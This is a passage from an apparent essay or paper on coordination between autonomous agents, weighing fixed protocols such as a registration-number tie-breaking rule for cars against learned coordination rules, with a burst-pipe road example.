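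Protocols can also be more general than traffic laws. If the cars can exchange messages, the rule "the car with the lower registration number goes first" breaks a tie between any two of them, even in places no one planned for. The rule is arbitrary, like the tie-breaking network that Treutlein and colleagues wanted to exclude from the task, but firms that want to avoid crashes have no reason to exclude it. The written principles that Hayler and colleagues tested are another agreement of this kind, since they apply to any game an agent can read about.

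The objection therefore holds for situations that recur and have a name, and a protocol is the better choice for them. The case for a learning rule is stronger where the players have no communication channel, or where they must do more than break a tie. A rule about registration numbers works at the burst pipe only after both cars have recognized that they want the same gap, that one of them must wait, and that the uphill car with room behind it can back up more easily than the one with a queue. Such judgements are hard to list in advance, and agents from different firms would have to reach them separately.
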